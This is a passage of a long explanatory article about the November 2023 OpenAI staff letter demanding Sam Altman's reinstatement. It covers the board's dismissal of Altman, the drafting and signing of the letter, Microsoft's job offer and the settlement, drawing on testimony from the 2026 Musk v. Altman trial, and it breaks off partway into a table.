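# The November 2023 OpenAI staff letter: who wrote it, who signed it and why

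## Altman's dismissal and the weekend before the letter

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. On 20 November 2023, nearly all of its roughly 770 employees signed a letter telling its board of directors that they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Sam Altman. The board had dismissed Altman as chief executive three days earlier.

The signers knew much less about Altman's dismissal than the public does now. Much of the detail came out in 2025 and 2026 through *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Microsoft. The case went to trial in Oakland in April and May 2026. Some witnesses testified in court and others in depositions (sworn testimony taken before trial).

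### Who controlled OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, described its aim as research for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The research proved expensive, so OpenAI restructured in 2019 to raise capital, and Microsoft went on to invest 13 billion dollars. The nonprofit's board still governed the business, and most of the directors held no equity. OpenAI (2023) restated this arrangement when it announced Altman's dismissal, saying that the board's responsibility was to advance its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI with better-than-human abilities) benefits all of humanity.

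Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote out directors whose decisions they dislike. OpenAI's investors had little recourse because, as Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day of the letter, they had no say in its governance. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit for investors or for employees with a stake, and that OpenAI's charter includes a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. The firm also noted that the directors still owed the nonprofit corporation the usual duties of board members, including loyalty. It is unclear what loyalty to the corporation requires when its purpose is to benefit everyone else.

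Under the bylaws attached to the 2017 filing, the directors were the nonprofit's only members, and a majority of them could remove any director by written consent, with or without cause. This required no meeting or prior notice. A board meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to every director. The board could dismiss officers such as the chief executive at will, but doing so without a meeting required the written consent of all the directors.

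The board had six members in mid-November 2023, so four of them could remove the other two without warning and become the whole board. The bylaws date from January 2016 and OpenAI may have amended them since, but the events of 2023 fit them well.

Altman and his fellow co-founder Brockman, who chaired the board, lost their seats. The four directors who acted against them were Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, led research, product and safety. She was not a director, but she had more to do with the dismissal than almost anyone outside the board. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft,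 was not a director either, and Microsoft had no board seat despite investing billions of dollars in OpenAI.

### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever said in his October 2025 deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible while most of the board was friendly to Altman. Several directors then left in quick succession for unrelated reasons, and Altman no longer had a friendly majority.

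Sutskever took his concerns to the independent directors, and after some discussion one of them (most likely D'Angelo, as he remembered it) asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. He sent it only to the independent directors, using a form of disappearing email, because he feared a leak and believed that Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them. He wrote a second memo about Brockman. When asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered, "Termination."

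On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Sutskever confirmed at trial that he had written of a "consistent pattern of lying". The examples were mostly about how Altman ran the company. In one, Altman had supposedly misled Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior executive, thought about a safety review of the new model GPT-4 Turbo. In another, he had told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

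Sutskever had seen some of this himself, but most of the evidence came from Murati, including most or all of the screenshots. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) lists documentation of text messages among the material she passed on, along with allegations of mismanagement during Altman's earlier time at Y Combinator, a start-up incubator. Sutskever heard the Y Combinator allegations from Murati, who had heard them from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, and Sutskever never checked them with Lightcap. His memo suggested that the directors might want to talk to several named colleagues, but he knew of no one on the board who had followed that up. He had not questioned the people involved in the episodes either. It "didn't occur to me", he testified, adding that he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge in such matters.

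That weakness doesn't make the memo wrong, but it does mean that the memo and Murati's own testimony shouldn't count as two fully independent accounts. Murati had complained to Altman in writing as early as September 2022 about "constant panic" and changing priorities. In video testimony for the 2026 trial, she said that he had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. She also described her concerns as "completely management related".

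By then, the independent directors had worries of their own. Toner testified that what they heard from Sutskever and Murati added materially to those worries, and that the decision to dismiss Altman had no single cause. The directors discussed among themselves "a pattern of behavior" related to his candour and his resistance to board oversight. Altman rejected this description and told the jury that he believed he was honest and trustworthy.

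### Friday 17 November

Field reports that on Thursday 16 November the four directors all signed papers ending Altman's employment and naming Murati interim chief executive.

The board announced Altman's dismissal on Friday. It said it had concluded after "a deliberative review process" that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work, and that it no longer had confidence in him. The directors gave no other reason and cited no incident. They thanked Altman for his contributions and expressed the "utmost confidence" in Murati.

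The same announcement removed Brockman as chairman but kept him at the company, reporting to the new chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023), published the same day, reported three more departures, including Pachocki's. Microsoft appeared to have been as surprised as everyone else.

### Saturday 18 November

On Saturday morning Lightcap tried to reassure the staff in a memo, which said the board had not acted over "malfeasance" or anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023), a running account of that weekend's press reports, reported that Lightcap gave no further details.

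So an employee who had read both documents knew that the directors no longer trusted Altman but could not judge whether they were right, because the board gave staff no specific examples. Toner gave none in public until May 2024, when she said, among other things, that the directors had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). Staff did not know about Murati's role either. According to Toner, Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in their decision.

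The directors seem not to have foreseen the trouble. Sutskever, who sat on the board, testified that he had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the affair and concluded that the board had not realised that firing Altman would destabilise the company, and had given him no chance to address its concerns (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*). Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

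By Saturday afternoon, Altman's dismissal was already in doubt. Altman and Brockman were pitching a new AI company to investors, and OpenAI's investors were pressing for Altman's return. The Verge reported that the board had agreed "in principle" to resign and take Altman back, but had then wavered past a 5 p.m. deadline, after which many staff planned to quit. It was unclear at the time whether any of them did. That night Kwon wrote to employees that the company was "optimistic" about getting Altman and Brockman back. Much of the reporting on these talks relied on anonymous sources, some of whom presumably wanted Altman reinstated and had reason to make it sound likely.

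Sutskever testified that the directors also held a call on Saturday or Sunday with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was "very unhappy" about the idea and remembered the other directors as much more open to it. He said the talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles, which he could not specify. This account is his recollection two years later, and he did not know which side had approached the other.

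Sutskever recalled that, at a meeting after the dismissal, the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not come back, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent, and thought she had put it even more directly than that. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but that he did not agree in this case.

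The board's legal position helps explain Toner's answer. A director whose duty is to humanity, not to shareholders or staff, can believe that the world might be better off without a particular company. That does not mean it was true of OpenAI in November 2023, and the idea would have been hard to hear for employees who had been given no examples of what Altman had done.

### Sunday 19 November

Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday for talks with the executives. The board had named Murati interim chief executive two days earlier, but she and several colleagues were now trying to get the directors to reinstate both men and then resign, according to press reports that Oreskovic collected. The plan for a new board included Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and someone from Microsoft.

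Messages that came out at the trial give some idea of how the talks failed. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 texts over 14 hours, starting early on Sunday evening. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to accept some new "configuration", but that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it didn't work. Later Altman asked Murati whether things were going well or badly. "Directionally very bad," she answered. She told him that the directors were convinced he had to go and had taken her through all their reasons. Altman asked why, in that case, they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". The messages don't show whether the board had changed its mind or had never been as close to a deal as the press reports suggested.

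In another statement that Sunday, the board stood by its decision as "the only path to advance and defend the mission of ..." and said that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. The statement was firmer than Friday's announcement but hardly more specific. Murati texted Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this", apparently meaning the statement.

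Murati also told Altman that the directors wanted a new chief executive that night, and that it would not be her. They had picked Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch. Few at OpenAI can have expected the choice, and Murati described him to Altman as "rando twitch guy". She hoped that Nadella could help reverse the decision. Toner announced Shear's appointment to the staff on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. Shear was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days, and Altman got the job back before the week was out.

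## What the letter said, who drafted it and how it gathered signatures

The letter began circulating inside OpenAI on Monday 20 November, within hours of Shear's appointment. The signers addressed it to the whole board, including Sutskever, who also signed it. They began with their own record, writing that they had "developed the best models" and that their work on safety and governance "shapes global norms", and devoted the rest of the letter to the directors.

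### The charges against the board

The signers objected to "the process" by which the directors had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board, and wrote that it had "undermined our mission and company", according to the long extracts in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. They did not claim that Altman had been honest with the board, so an employee could agree with their criticism without deciding whether the board's accusation was true. The criticism has held up fairly well, and Sutskever later called the process rushed.

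The signers added that the executives had made "many requests for specific facts" and that the directors had "never provided any written evidence". The directors may not have handed any over, but written evidence did exist, in Sutskever's memo and the screenshots Murati had given him. In his 2025 deposition, Sutskever said it was "possible and likely" that he had shown Murati the finished memo, though he had no definite memory of it. He said he had shown it to nobody else at OpenAI before it went to the directors. He and Murati therefore signed a complaint about missing evidence when they had supplied a good deal of it themselves, which most of the other signers can't have known.

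The signers then described the weekend's talks from the executives' side. They wrote that the leadership team had advised the directors to resign and put in place "a qualified board", calling this "the most stabilizing path forward", and had worked "around the clock" on an agreement. According to press reports on Sunday, Murati and her colleagues were pushing for much the same thing, so there is little reason to doubt that they gave this advice. But the advice was hardly neutral, because the same executives were trying to get Altman reinstated.

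The signers next objected that the board had replaced Murati as interim chief executive "within two days" of its original decision and "against the best interests of the company". The timing is about right. Whether the change was against the company's interests depends partly on what the directors could still expect of Murati. In the text messages that Field describes, Altman asked Murati whether D'Angelo knew that she had rehired him, and she said yes. The directors were unlikely to keep an interim chief executive who had reversed their main decision.

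Toner, a board member at the time, testified that Murati had not wanted to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the dismissal, and did not seem to understand that her own support would legitimise it. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow", Toner said, without realising that "she was the wind". Employees knew none of this, and as far as they could tell, the board had replaced a senior colleague with a stranger.

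The charge of incompetence was the bluntest. The signers told the directors that they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", and that the staff could not work for people who lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". OpenAI's lawyer later tried to get Sutskever to say something similar. Sutskever said that Toner and McCauley seemed to have "some familiarity" with the company's operations but that he found it hard to assess, and that he saw McCauley on the premises about as often as there were board meetings. His remark that the board was inexperienced supports the charge better than these mild answers do, as does WilmerHale's finding that the directors had not foreseen the upheaval. But the directors could have handled the dismissal badly and still been right about Altman.

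### The remark about destroying the company

The signers also wrote that the board had told the executives that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. The Associated Press reported this claim the same day, in a story The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* (2023). None of the four directors answered the agency's calls or emails.

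Two of them have since confirmed its substance. Sutskever did so in his deposition, as described above, and Toner did so much earlier, in a *Wall Street Journal* interview on 7 December 2023, which Robison (2023) summarised in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*. Toner said that an OpenAI lawyer, whom she did not name, had told her that the dismissal might bring the company down, and that she would therefore be in breach of her fiduciary duties if she did not resign at once. She regarded this as an "intimidation tactic". According to The Decoder's article on the same interview, *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*, her remark was a reply to what the lawyer had said.

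The two accounts differ on whom Toner was answering. In Sutskever's, it was the executives, who predicted that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman. In Toner's, it was a lawyer who made a claim about her legal duties. Both could describe one meeting, if the lawyer was there with the executives, or Toner may have made the point more than once. If she was answering the lawyer, her remark was a narrow legal argument that the company's collapse would not by itself prove a breach of duty. The same words sound like indifference to the company's survival when said to executives who were pleading for it, and the signers reported them without mentioning the lawyer.

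The legal argument has some support in OpenAI's charter, under which the organisation will "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others to achieve this outcome", the outcome being safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence. OpenAI could therefore fulfil its mission without building the technology itself. It is much harder to argue that OpenAI's collapse that week would have helped the mission, because the researchers would most likely have carried on with the same work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above them.

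Toner told the *Journal* that the goal had been to make OpenAI stronger, and after leaving the board she wrote that the directors had not been trying to slow the company's work. Murati gave Altman a harsher version on the night itself, telling him that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want his "hand on agi". She was paraphrasing them in a private message to the man they had dismissed, and her version may have lost some nuance.

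The signers seem to have reported a real remark, but they attributed it to the whole board. One director made it, and another, Sutskever, testified that he disagreed. It is unclear what D'Angelo and McCauley thought.

### What the signers threatened and demanded

The employees wrote that they "may choose to resign from OpenAI" and join the new Microsoft AI subsidiary that Altman and Brockman were to run. They added that Microsoft had assured them of jobs there. Much of the press coverage made the threat sound firmer. Mobile World Live, citing a *New York Times* report, described employees as "stating they would quit" if Altman did not return.

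In the next sentence, however, the signers were less guarded and wrote that they "will take this step imminently" unless the board gave way. The two sentences are hard to reconcile. An employee who signed and then stayed could fairly say they had only mentioned a possibility, while anyone negotiating with the board could point to the word "imminently". Nobody resigned by signing, and the signers set no date. The directors apparently recognized this. They were ready to test whether employees would really leave, according to a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations cited in a Financial Times report, which also ran in The Irish Times as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

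The signers wanted every current director to resign. They also wanted the board to reinstate Altman and Brockman and to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd". Taylor's name had already come up in Sunday's talks. Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas, had left OpenAI's board earlier that year. The words "such as" left room to negotiate over who would be appointed. The signers did not say whether Altman and Brockman should regain their board seats as well as their jobs.

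Only the directors could choose a new board, so the staff had to ask directors they considered incompetent to choose their own successors before leaving.

The letter's demand that directors resign made no exception for Sutskever, who signed it without saying whether he would give up his seat. The Irish Times described the ultimatum as aimed at the three directors who were still refusing to resign, which was true in practice once Sutskever had changed sides.

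### When the text was finished

Two details help date the final version. The signers complained about Murati's replacement, so they must have finished it after the board chose Shear on Sunday. They also called the Microsoft subsidiary "newly announced", and Nadella announced it at about midnight in San Francisco. The news list in The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge* has a report on his announcement at 12:17 a.m. Pacific time and one on the letter, with Sutskever among the signers, at 6:49 a.m. The signers therefore finished the final version within a window of roughly six and a half hours.

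An earlier draft may well have existed before the Microsoft announcement. Many employees had already planned to resign if Saturday's deadline passed without a deal. In texts exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter, and she replied that it "wouldn't matter". Field doesn't say when he asked, so Altman could have meant either the final text or a version from before the announcement. If employees were already signing an earlier version, some of them may have agreed to leave before they knew that Microsoft would take them.

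### Who drafted it

Little has been reported about who drafted the letter. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that it was drafted by longtime employees, and that they had the most standing in the company and the most equity. The other main claim came from Fortune's editor-in-chief on the day of the letter. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, wrote that a petition was circulating within OpenAI "which I understand one of the VC [venture capital] firms helped draft". She mentioned this in passing in a commentary, and did not name the firm or describe her source.

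Both claims could be true, since senior employees could have written a draft and an investor's lawyers or advisers could have worked on it. A venture capital firm would have had a reason to help. As Shontell pointed out, OpenAI's venture investors could see their money "go to zero" without Altman and Brockman, and they could not fund a new company for the two men if both worked at Microsoft. But a motive doesn't show that any firm took part, and the claim that one did is a single unsourced line.

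Evidence from the 2026 trial points loosely towards the executives. Early on Monday, Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that Sutskever had signed "our petition". "Our" could mean that she had helped organise it or only that she had signed and supported it. Altman's question about sending the letter shows that he knew of it before it reached the board and discussed the timing with its most senior signer, but not that he wrote any of it. According to a summary by Particle News, Murati testified that employees had pushed for Altman's reinstatement on their own. She had an interest in saying so, and her answer does not rule out that someone outside the company polished the letter's wording.

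The letter's contents are a better clue. Whoever wrote it knew that the executives had repeatedly asked for evidence, what they had advised the directors to do, what Toner had said in private, and what Microsoft had promised. Most OpenAI employees had not been in those conversations, so the writer either belonged to the small group around the executives or was getting information from it. This fits the senior OpenAI employees in Business Insider's account fairly well. It does not exclude an investor, because investors were pressing for Altman's return all weekend and were presumably hearing about the talks.

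None of these accounts names an individual drafter. Nor do they identify the person who first sent the letter round.

### How the count grew

Shontell's commentary, published at 11:39 a.m. Eastern time on Monday (8:39 a.m. in San Francisco), put the number of signers at over 500. Reuters' *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023) reported about 500, citing a person familiar with the matter. Zahn (2023), in *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*, counted nearly 600 on a copy that ABC News had obtained, and Silicon Republic found 599 on the published version. The total passed 700 later that day, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. People with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that 747 of 770 employees (97 per cent) had signed by the end of Monday. Field (2026)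 put the final number at more than 750.

Most of the differences come from timing, since news organisations worked from copies made at different hours and a figure could soon be out of date. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) still had "at least 725" on Tuesday, below the Financial Times figure for the night before. Reporters also disagreed about the size of the company. Shontell gave 500 signatures out of a staff of about 700, while FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* gave a similar number out of roughly 770. Five hundred signatures would be 71 per cent of the smaller staff figure and 65 per cent of the larger. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* gave only a percentage, more than 95 per cent by mid-afternoon on Monday, which would be at least 732 people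 out of 770.

The Associated Press had a copy of the letter, which listed enough names to make up a majority of the staff, but it could not independently confirm that all of them belonged to OpenAI employees. A company spokesperson confirmed that the board had received the letter, which shows that it was real but doesn't verify the names. A few false, duplicate or outdated names could easily account for the gap between 747 and "more than 750", but an overwhelming majority would still have signed. The number of employees was also slightly uncertain, because Pachocki and two colleagues had resigned on Friday.

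How people added their names is less clear. The Associated Press and FOX Business had copies, but neither explained how the organisers collected signatures overnight or checked them. Defence lawyers in *Musk v. Altman* put a 15-page copy into evidence on 6 May 2026, and most of its pages presumably list names.

Employees also showed their support publicly that night. Many, including Murati, posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on X, where colleagues could see who was taking sides. Altman answered many of the posts with heart emojis.

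### The names at the top

Murati's name came first on the list. She had been interim chief executive until a few hours earlier and was still one of the company's most senior people, so an employee who opened the letter overnight would have seen at once that the leadership supported it.

Reuters reported that about 500 members of staff, "apart from" Murati, Sutskever and Lightcap, had said they would resign. The phrase is ambiguous, but Reuters almost certainly meant that the three executives had signed in addition to the 500. Lightcap, who had tried to reassure employees on Saturday, was therefore threatening to leave with them on Monday. Noam Brown, a research scientist, also signed and wrote on X that without Altman and Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern".

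Sutskever was the most surprising signatory. Staff had put growing pressure on him over the weekend, according to people familiar with the situation, and on Monday he said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal and had never intended to harm OpenAI. When Murati told Scott that morning that they were "close to having the board resign", Scott asked, "For real this time?" She said she thought so, because Sutskever had signed. But the other three directors, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, had not signed, and they were still a majority of the four-member board.

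## Microsoft's job offer and the pressure on the board

On Saturday, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley could still have waited. Anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow Altman would have had to resign without knowing where they would work next, because the company he and Brockman were describing to investors was only a pitch. It had no computers and no right to use OpenAI's models. Microsoft had both, and by Monday morning it had offered the two men jobs.

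### What Microsoft promised

Microsoft began planning within a day of Altman's dismissal. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from *Musk v. Altman* and reported that Nadella texted Altman on Saturday morning, "I have one idea." That evening he passed on a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer, and Altman replied only "kk". Smith wrote that Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (short for responsible artificial intelligence), and could file the papers when the state office in Washington opened on Monday. Microsoft would then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed".

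D'Angelo seems to have had some warning. According to the texts Field describes, when Altman and Nadella turned down his compromise on Sunday, they also told him it was time to prepare "plan b", presumably the move to Microsoft.

Nadella (2023) announced the plan at about midnight on Sunday, writing in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. He did not say how many colleagues he meant, and he did not mention pay. Fortune (2023) reported that he had been working until late on Sunday to get Altman back into OpenAI, and that hiring Altman instead would probably protect Microsoft's share price when the market opened.

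A few hours later, the signers described a broader promise, writing that Microsoft "has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees". They did not say who had given the assurance or in what form, and most of them must have heard it second-hand. Jones (2023) wrote on Monday evening in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* that Microsoft had not commented on hiring the whole staff, and that even Altman's move was reportedly not final.

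Microsoft's public commitment on pay came last. On Monday, Lightcap texted Altman and Nadella that paying OpenAI's employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested units (those he had already earned). The next day, Microsoft's Kevin Scott said publicly that if Altman did not return, Microsoft would hire every OpenAI employee who resigned and match their compensation. Both details come from a report in The Information, which Siegler quotes at length in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*. Nearly all the staff had signed by the time Scott made his pledge, so it can't explain most of the signatures, though the executives may have passed on private assurances about pay earlier.

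Salesforce was quicker. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, offered on Monday to match the full cash and equity pay of any OpenAI researcher who had resigned. He separately offered jobs to employees whose US visas were at risk. But Salesforce could not offer OpenAI's staff the chance to keep working with Altman and their colleagues.

Much of Microsoft's plan was in writing, in the company papers, the two public statements and the texts about cost. Siegler adds that Nadella had offers drawn up for Altman and Brockman. The assurance of jobs for everyone seems to have been verbal when most employees signed. GeekWire's account of the documents mentions no contract for an ordinary employee, no schedule for paying out the matched equity and no office space. Going back on Scott's public promise would have embarrassed Microsoft, but an employee who resigned on Monday morning would have had to trust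 that Microsoft would hire them.

### Why Nadella made the offer

Nadella testified to the jury in May 2026 that he had made the job offer because he feared a mass exit. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) quotes him as not wanting employees to "get picked off by these recruiters". He also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting or joining a rival company. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. In his deposition, he said hiring them all was "definitely not my preferred thing" but better than watching them go to competitors.

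*Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella denied having demanded Altman's reinstatement but acknowledged offering up to 29 billion dollars to bring Altman and others over. He also said that he had wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". That is hard to reconcile with his offer of jobs to anyone who left, which made the staff much harder to control. Microsoft was a defendant in the case, so he had reason to play down its influence.

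### The share sale

Employees also had money at stake at OpenAI itself. They held units that entitled them to part of the company's future profits, rather than ordinary shares. A tender offer, an arranged sale in which outside investors buy from employees, was due to close in early December and would let them sell some of these units. Thrive Capital, a New York venture capital firm, was leading it at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The Information reported that Altman's dismissal had put the sale at risk and, after his return, that it would go ahead.

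OpenAI has not published the size of a typical grant, so this example uses an invented holding. Suppose an employee had units worth $2 million at the December price and planned to sell half of them.

- If the sale went ahead, the employee would receive 1 million dollars before tax and keep units worth another million on paper.
- If the sale collapsed and OpenAI's value fell back to 29 billion dollars, its level in an earlier share sale that year, the employee would have no cash and units worth about 674,000 dollars.
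- If OpenAI fell apart, the units might be worth nothing. Microsoft's matching offer could then have restored up to 2 million, on terms that it never spelled out.

An employee in this position stood to lose a lot if Altman stayed away, even if they didn't resign. Signing the letter had little downside and might save the sale. That doesn't prove people signed for the money, since someone who simply wanted Altman back would have signed too.

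By Lightcap's figures, 25 billion dollars spread over about 770 employees comes to roughly 32 million each. A few very large holdings probably pull this mean far above what most people had. Sutskever's vested units, which the 25 billion leaves out, were worth 4 billion, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup*.

Siegler compares the total with a valuation of 29 billion dollars, which would mean that the staff had a claim on the entire company, leaving nothing for Microsoft and the other investors. Lightcap was probably using the December price of 86 billion, because the total is about a third of that, which is much more plausible. On his figures, matching everyone's equity, including Sutskever's vested units, would have cost Microsoft more than twice the 13 billion dollars it had invested in OpenAI.

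### Whether the threat was credible

Few employees may have wanted to work at Microsoft, but the threat could work as long as the directors believed that enough of them would go. If four out of five signers had been bluffing, about 150 people would still have left. Losing the senior researchers would have made this worse, and one of them, Pachocki, had already resigned on Friday. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign.

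Microsoft could also put the staff straight back to work. According to Piedmont Exedra's (2026) report of Nadella's testimony, it had an exclusive licence to use OpenAI's technology and a right to its "know-how". It also supplied the computers on which OpenAI ran. A start-up would have needed months to assemble as much. Nadella made the point publicly when the journalist Kara Swisher asked him what would happen if OpenAI disappeared, saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) reports his later explanation that he meant the computing power underneath OpenAI's models, the products on top, and the software interface customers use to reach them. He said he had been trying to reassure people, but his words can hardly have reassured the directors, because they meant that the work would continue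 even if OpenAI closed.

Toner's testimony is the best evidence of how the offer looked to the board. She said that it "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, and that Microsoft's involvement had "significantly increased the credibility" of the threat to leave en masse. It also gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Toner had voted for the failed dismissal, so she might be inclined to blame its failure on Microsoft's intervention. But her explanation makes sense if the same researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft.

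There were also good reasons to doubt that the signers would leave for Microsoft. They had written only that they "may" resign, and the directors were apparently ready to test the threat. Employees who left would have risked their units for a promise with no published terms. Altman and Brockman were still willing to return to OpenAI, so neither they nor Nadella wanted the Microsoft plan to go ahead if the board gave way. Some employees later called the idea a bluff.

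Altman testified that he could have made a lot of money and had a "much easier life" at Microsoft, California Insider reported. He was describing his devotion to OpenAI, but the remark also suggests that he could have accepted working at Microsoft. Murati also worried that staff would leave for other companies. On Monday morning she asked Nadella for a public statement to hold the team together, so that they would not "lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk, who had his own AI company. In June 2026 she still thought that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of a talk she gave at a Bloomberg conference.

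A complete walkout looks unlikely, but it looks quite likely that enough senior people would have left to cripple the company. A director who refused to give way would have been risking that.

### How the board gave way

Sutskever changed sides first. He testified that he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and had not known at first about Microsoft's plan, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). By Monday he had signed the letter. He told the jury he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported, and he called his reversal "a Hail Mary". Hemmadi (2026), in *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*, places the reversal after Microsoft's offer and the staff's threat, and quotes him explaining why he supported Altman's return: "had I not done this, the company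 would be destroyed".

Sutskever also had units worth $4 billion to lose. Musk's lawyer asked him in the 2025 deposition whether he had been worried about his equity that weekend, and he said he had not. He refused, on his own lawyer's instructions, to say what it had been worth. Nobody can check whether he was worried, but he had spent a year thinking about how to remove Altman, and he would have had little reason to do that if his equity had been his main concern.

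The other three had been looking for a way to run OpenAI without Altman. Shear had agreed to lead it after at least two other technology executives reportedly turned the board down. Toner testified that the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic and the possibility that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might run OpenAI. She thought it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Sutskever likewise recalled that the others were more open to the idea than he was. According to press reports, Amodei declined.

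Microsoft could not choose OpenAI's directors, but it could probably have blocked a merger that Anthropic had agreed to, if its 2019 terms with OpenAI still applied in 2023. GeekWire cites an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019 that gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", including any merger or dissolution. Such decisions needed a majority of the investing partners, weighted by contribution, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent. These approval rights may have been one of the practical obstacles that Sutskever could not specify.

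The remaining investors had less formal power but were persistent. According to press reports, those seeking Altman's return included Thrive, which was leading the share sale, and the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global. Their efforts that weekend did not stop the directors from appointing Shear on Sunday night.

By Tuesday 21 November, the dispute had shifted to who would sit on the new board. Altman texted Nadella and Scott that morning with "a positive update, ish", and during the day he suggested possible members to them and Smith. Scott rejected Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, with "strong strong no". An unredacted copy of the messages came out at the trial, where Nadella testified that he had objected to Greene and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors, according to GeekWire.

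Altman eventually proposed a board of Taylor, D'Angelo and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Smith called Summers "so mercurial" and thought him too risky, because Summers would help decide Altman's future. Altman was not happy either. He wrote "it's bullshit but i want to save this" and asked whether the Microsoft executives could live with it. Nadella asked for Summers' phone number. OpenAI announced Altman's return that night.

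Musk's lawyers argued that a profit-making company had in effect picked a charity's board. Nadella replied that Altman had started the discussion and that the directors could have ignored him. The American Bazaar reported that Microsoft had suggested 13 or 14 candidates, none of whom got a seat at first, though one of Nadella's suggestions, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined in March 2024. Microsoft's objections may have had more influence than its suggestions, since neither Greene nor Gordon joined and Altman wanted the company's consent before he settled. The verdict does not resolve the dispute, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, as KTVU's *Live updates* recorded, and the judge dismissed his claims on that basis.

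### The settlement

The signers got Altman and Brockman back, but the directors did not accept all of their terms.

| What the signers demanded | What the settlement provided |
|---|---|
| Every current director resigns | Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board; D'Angelo stayed |
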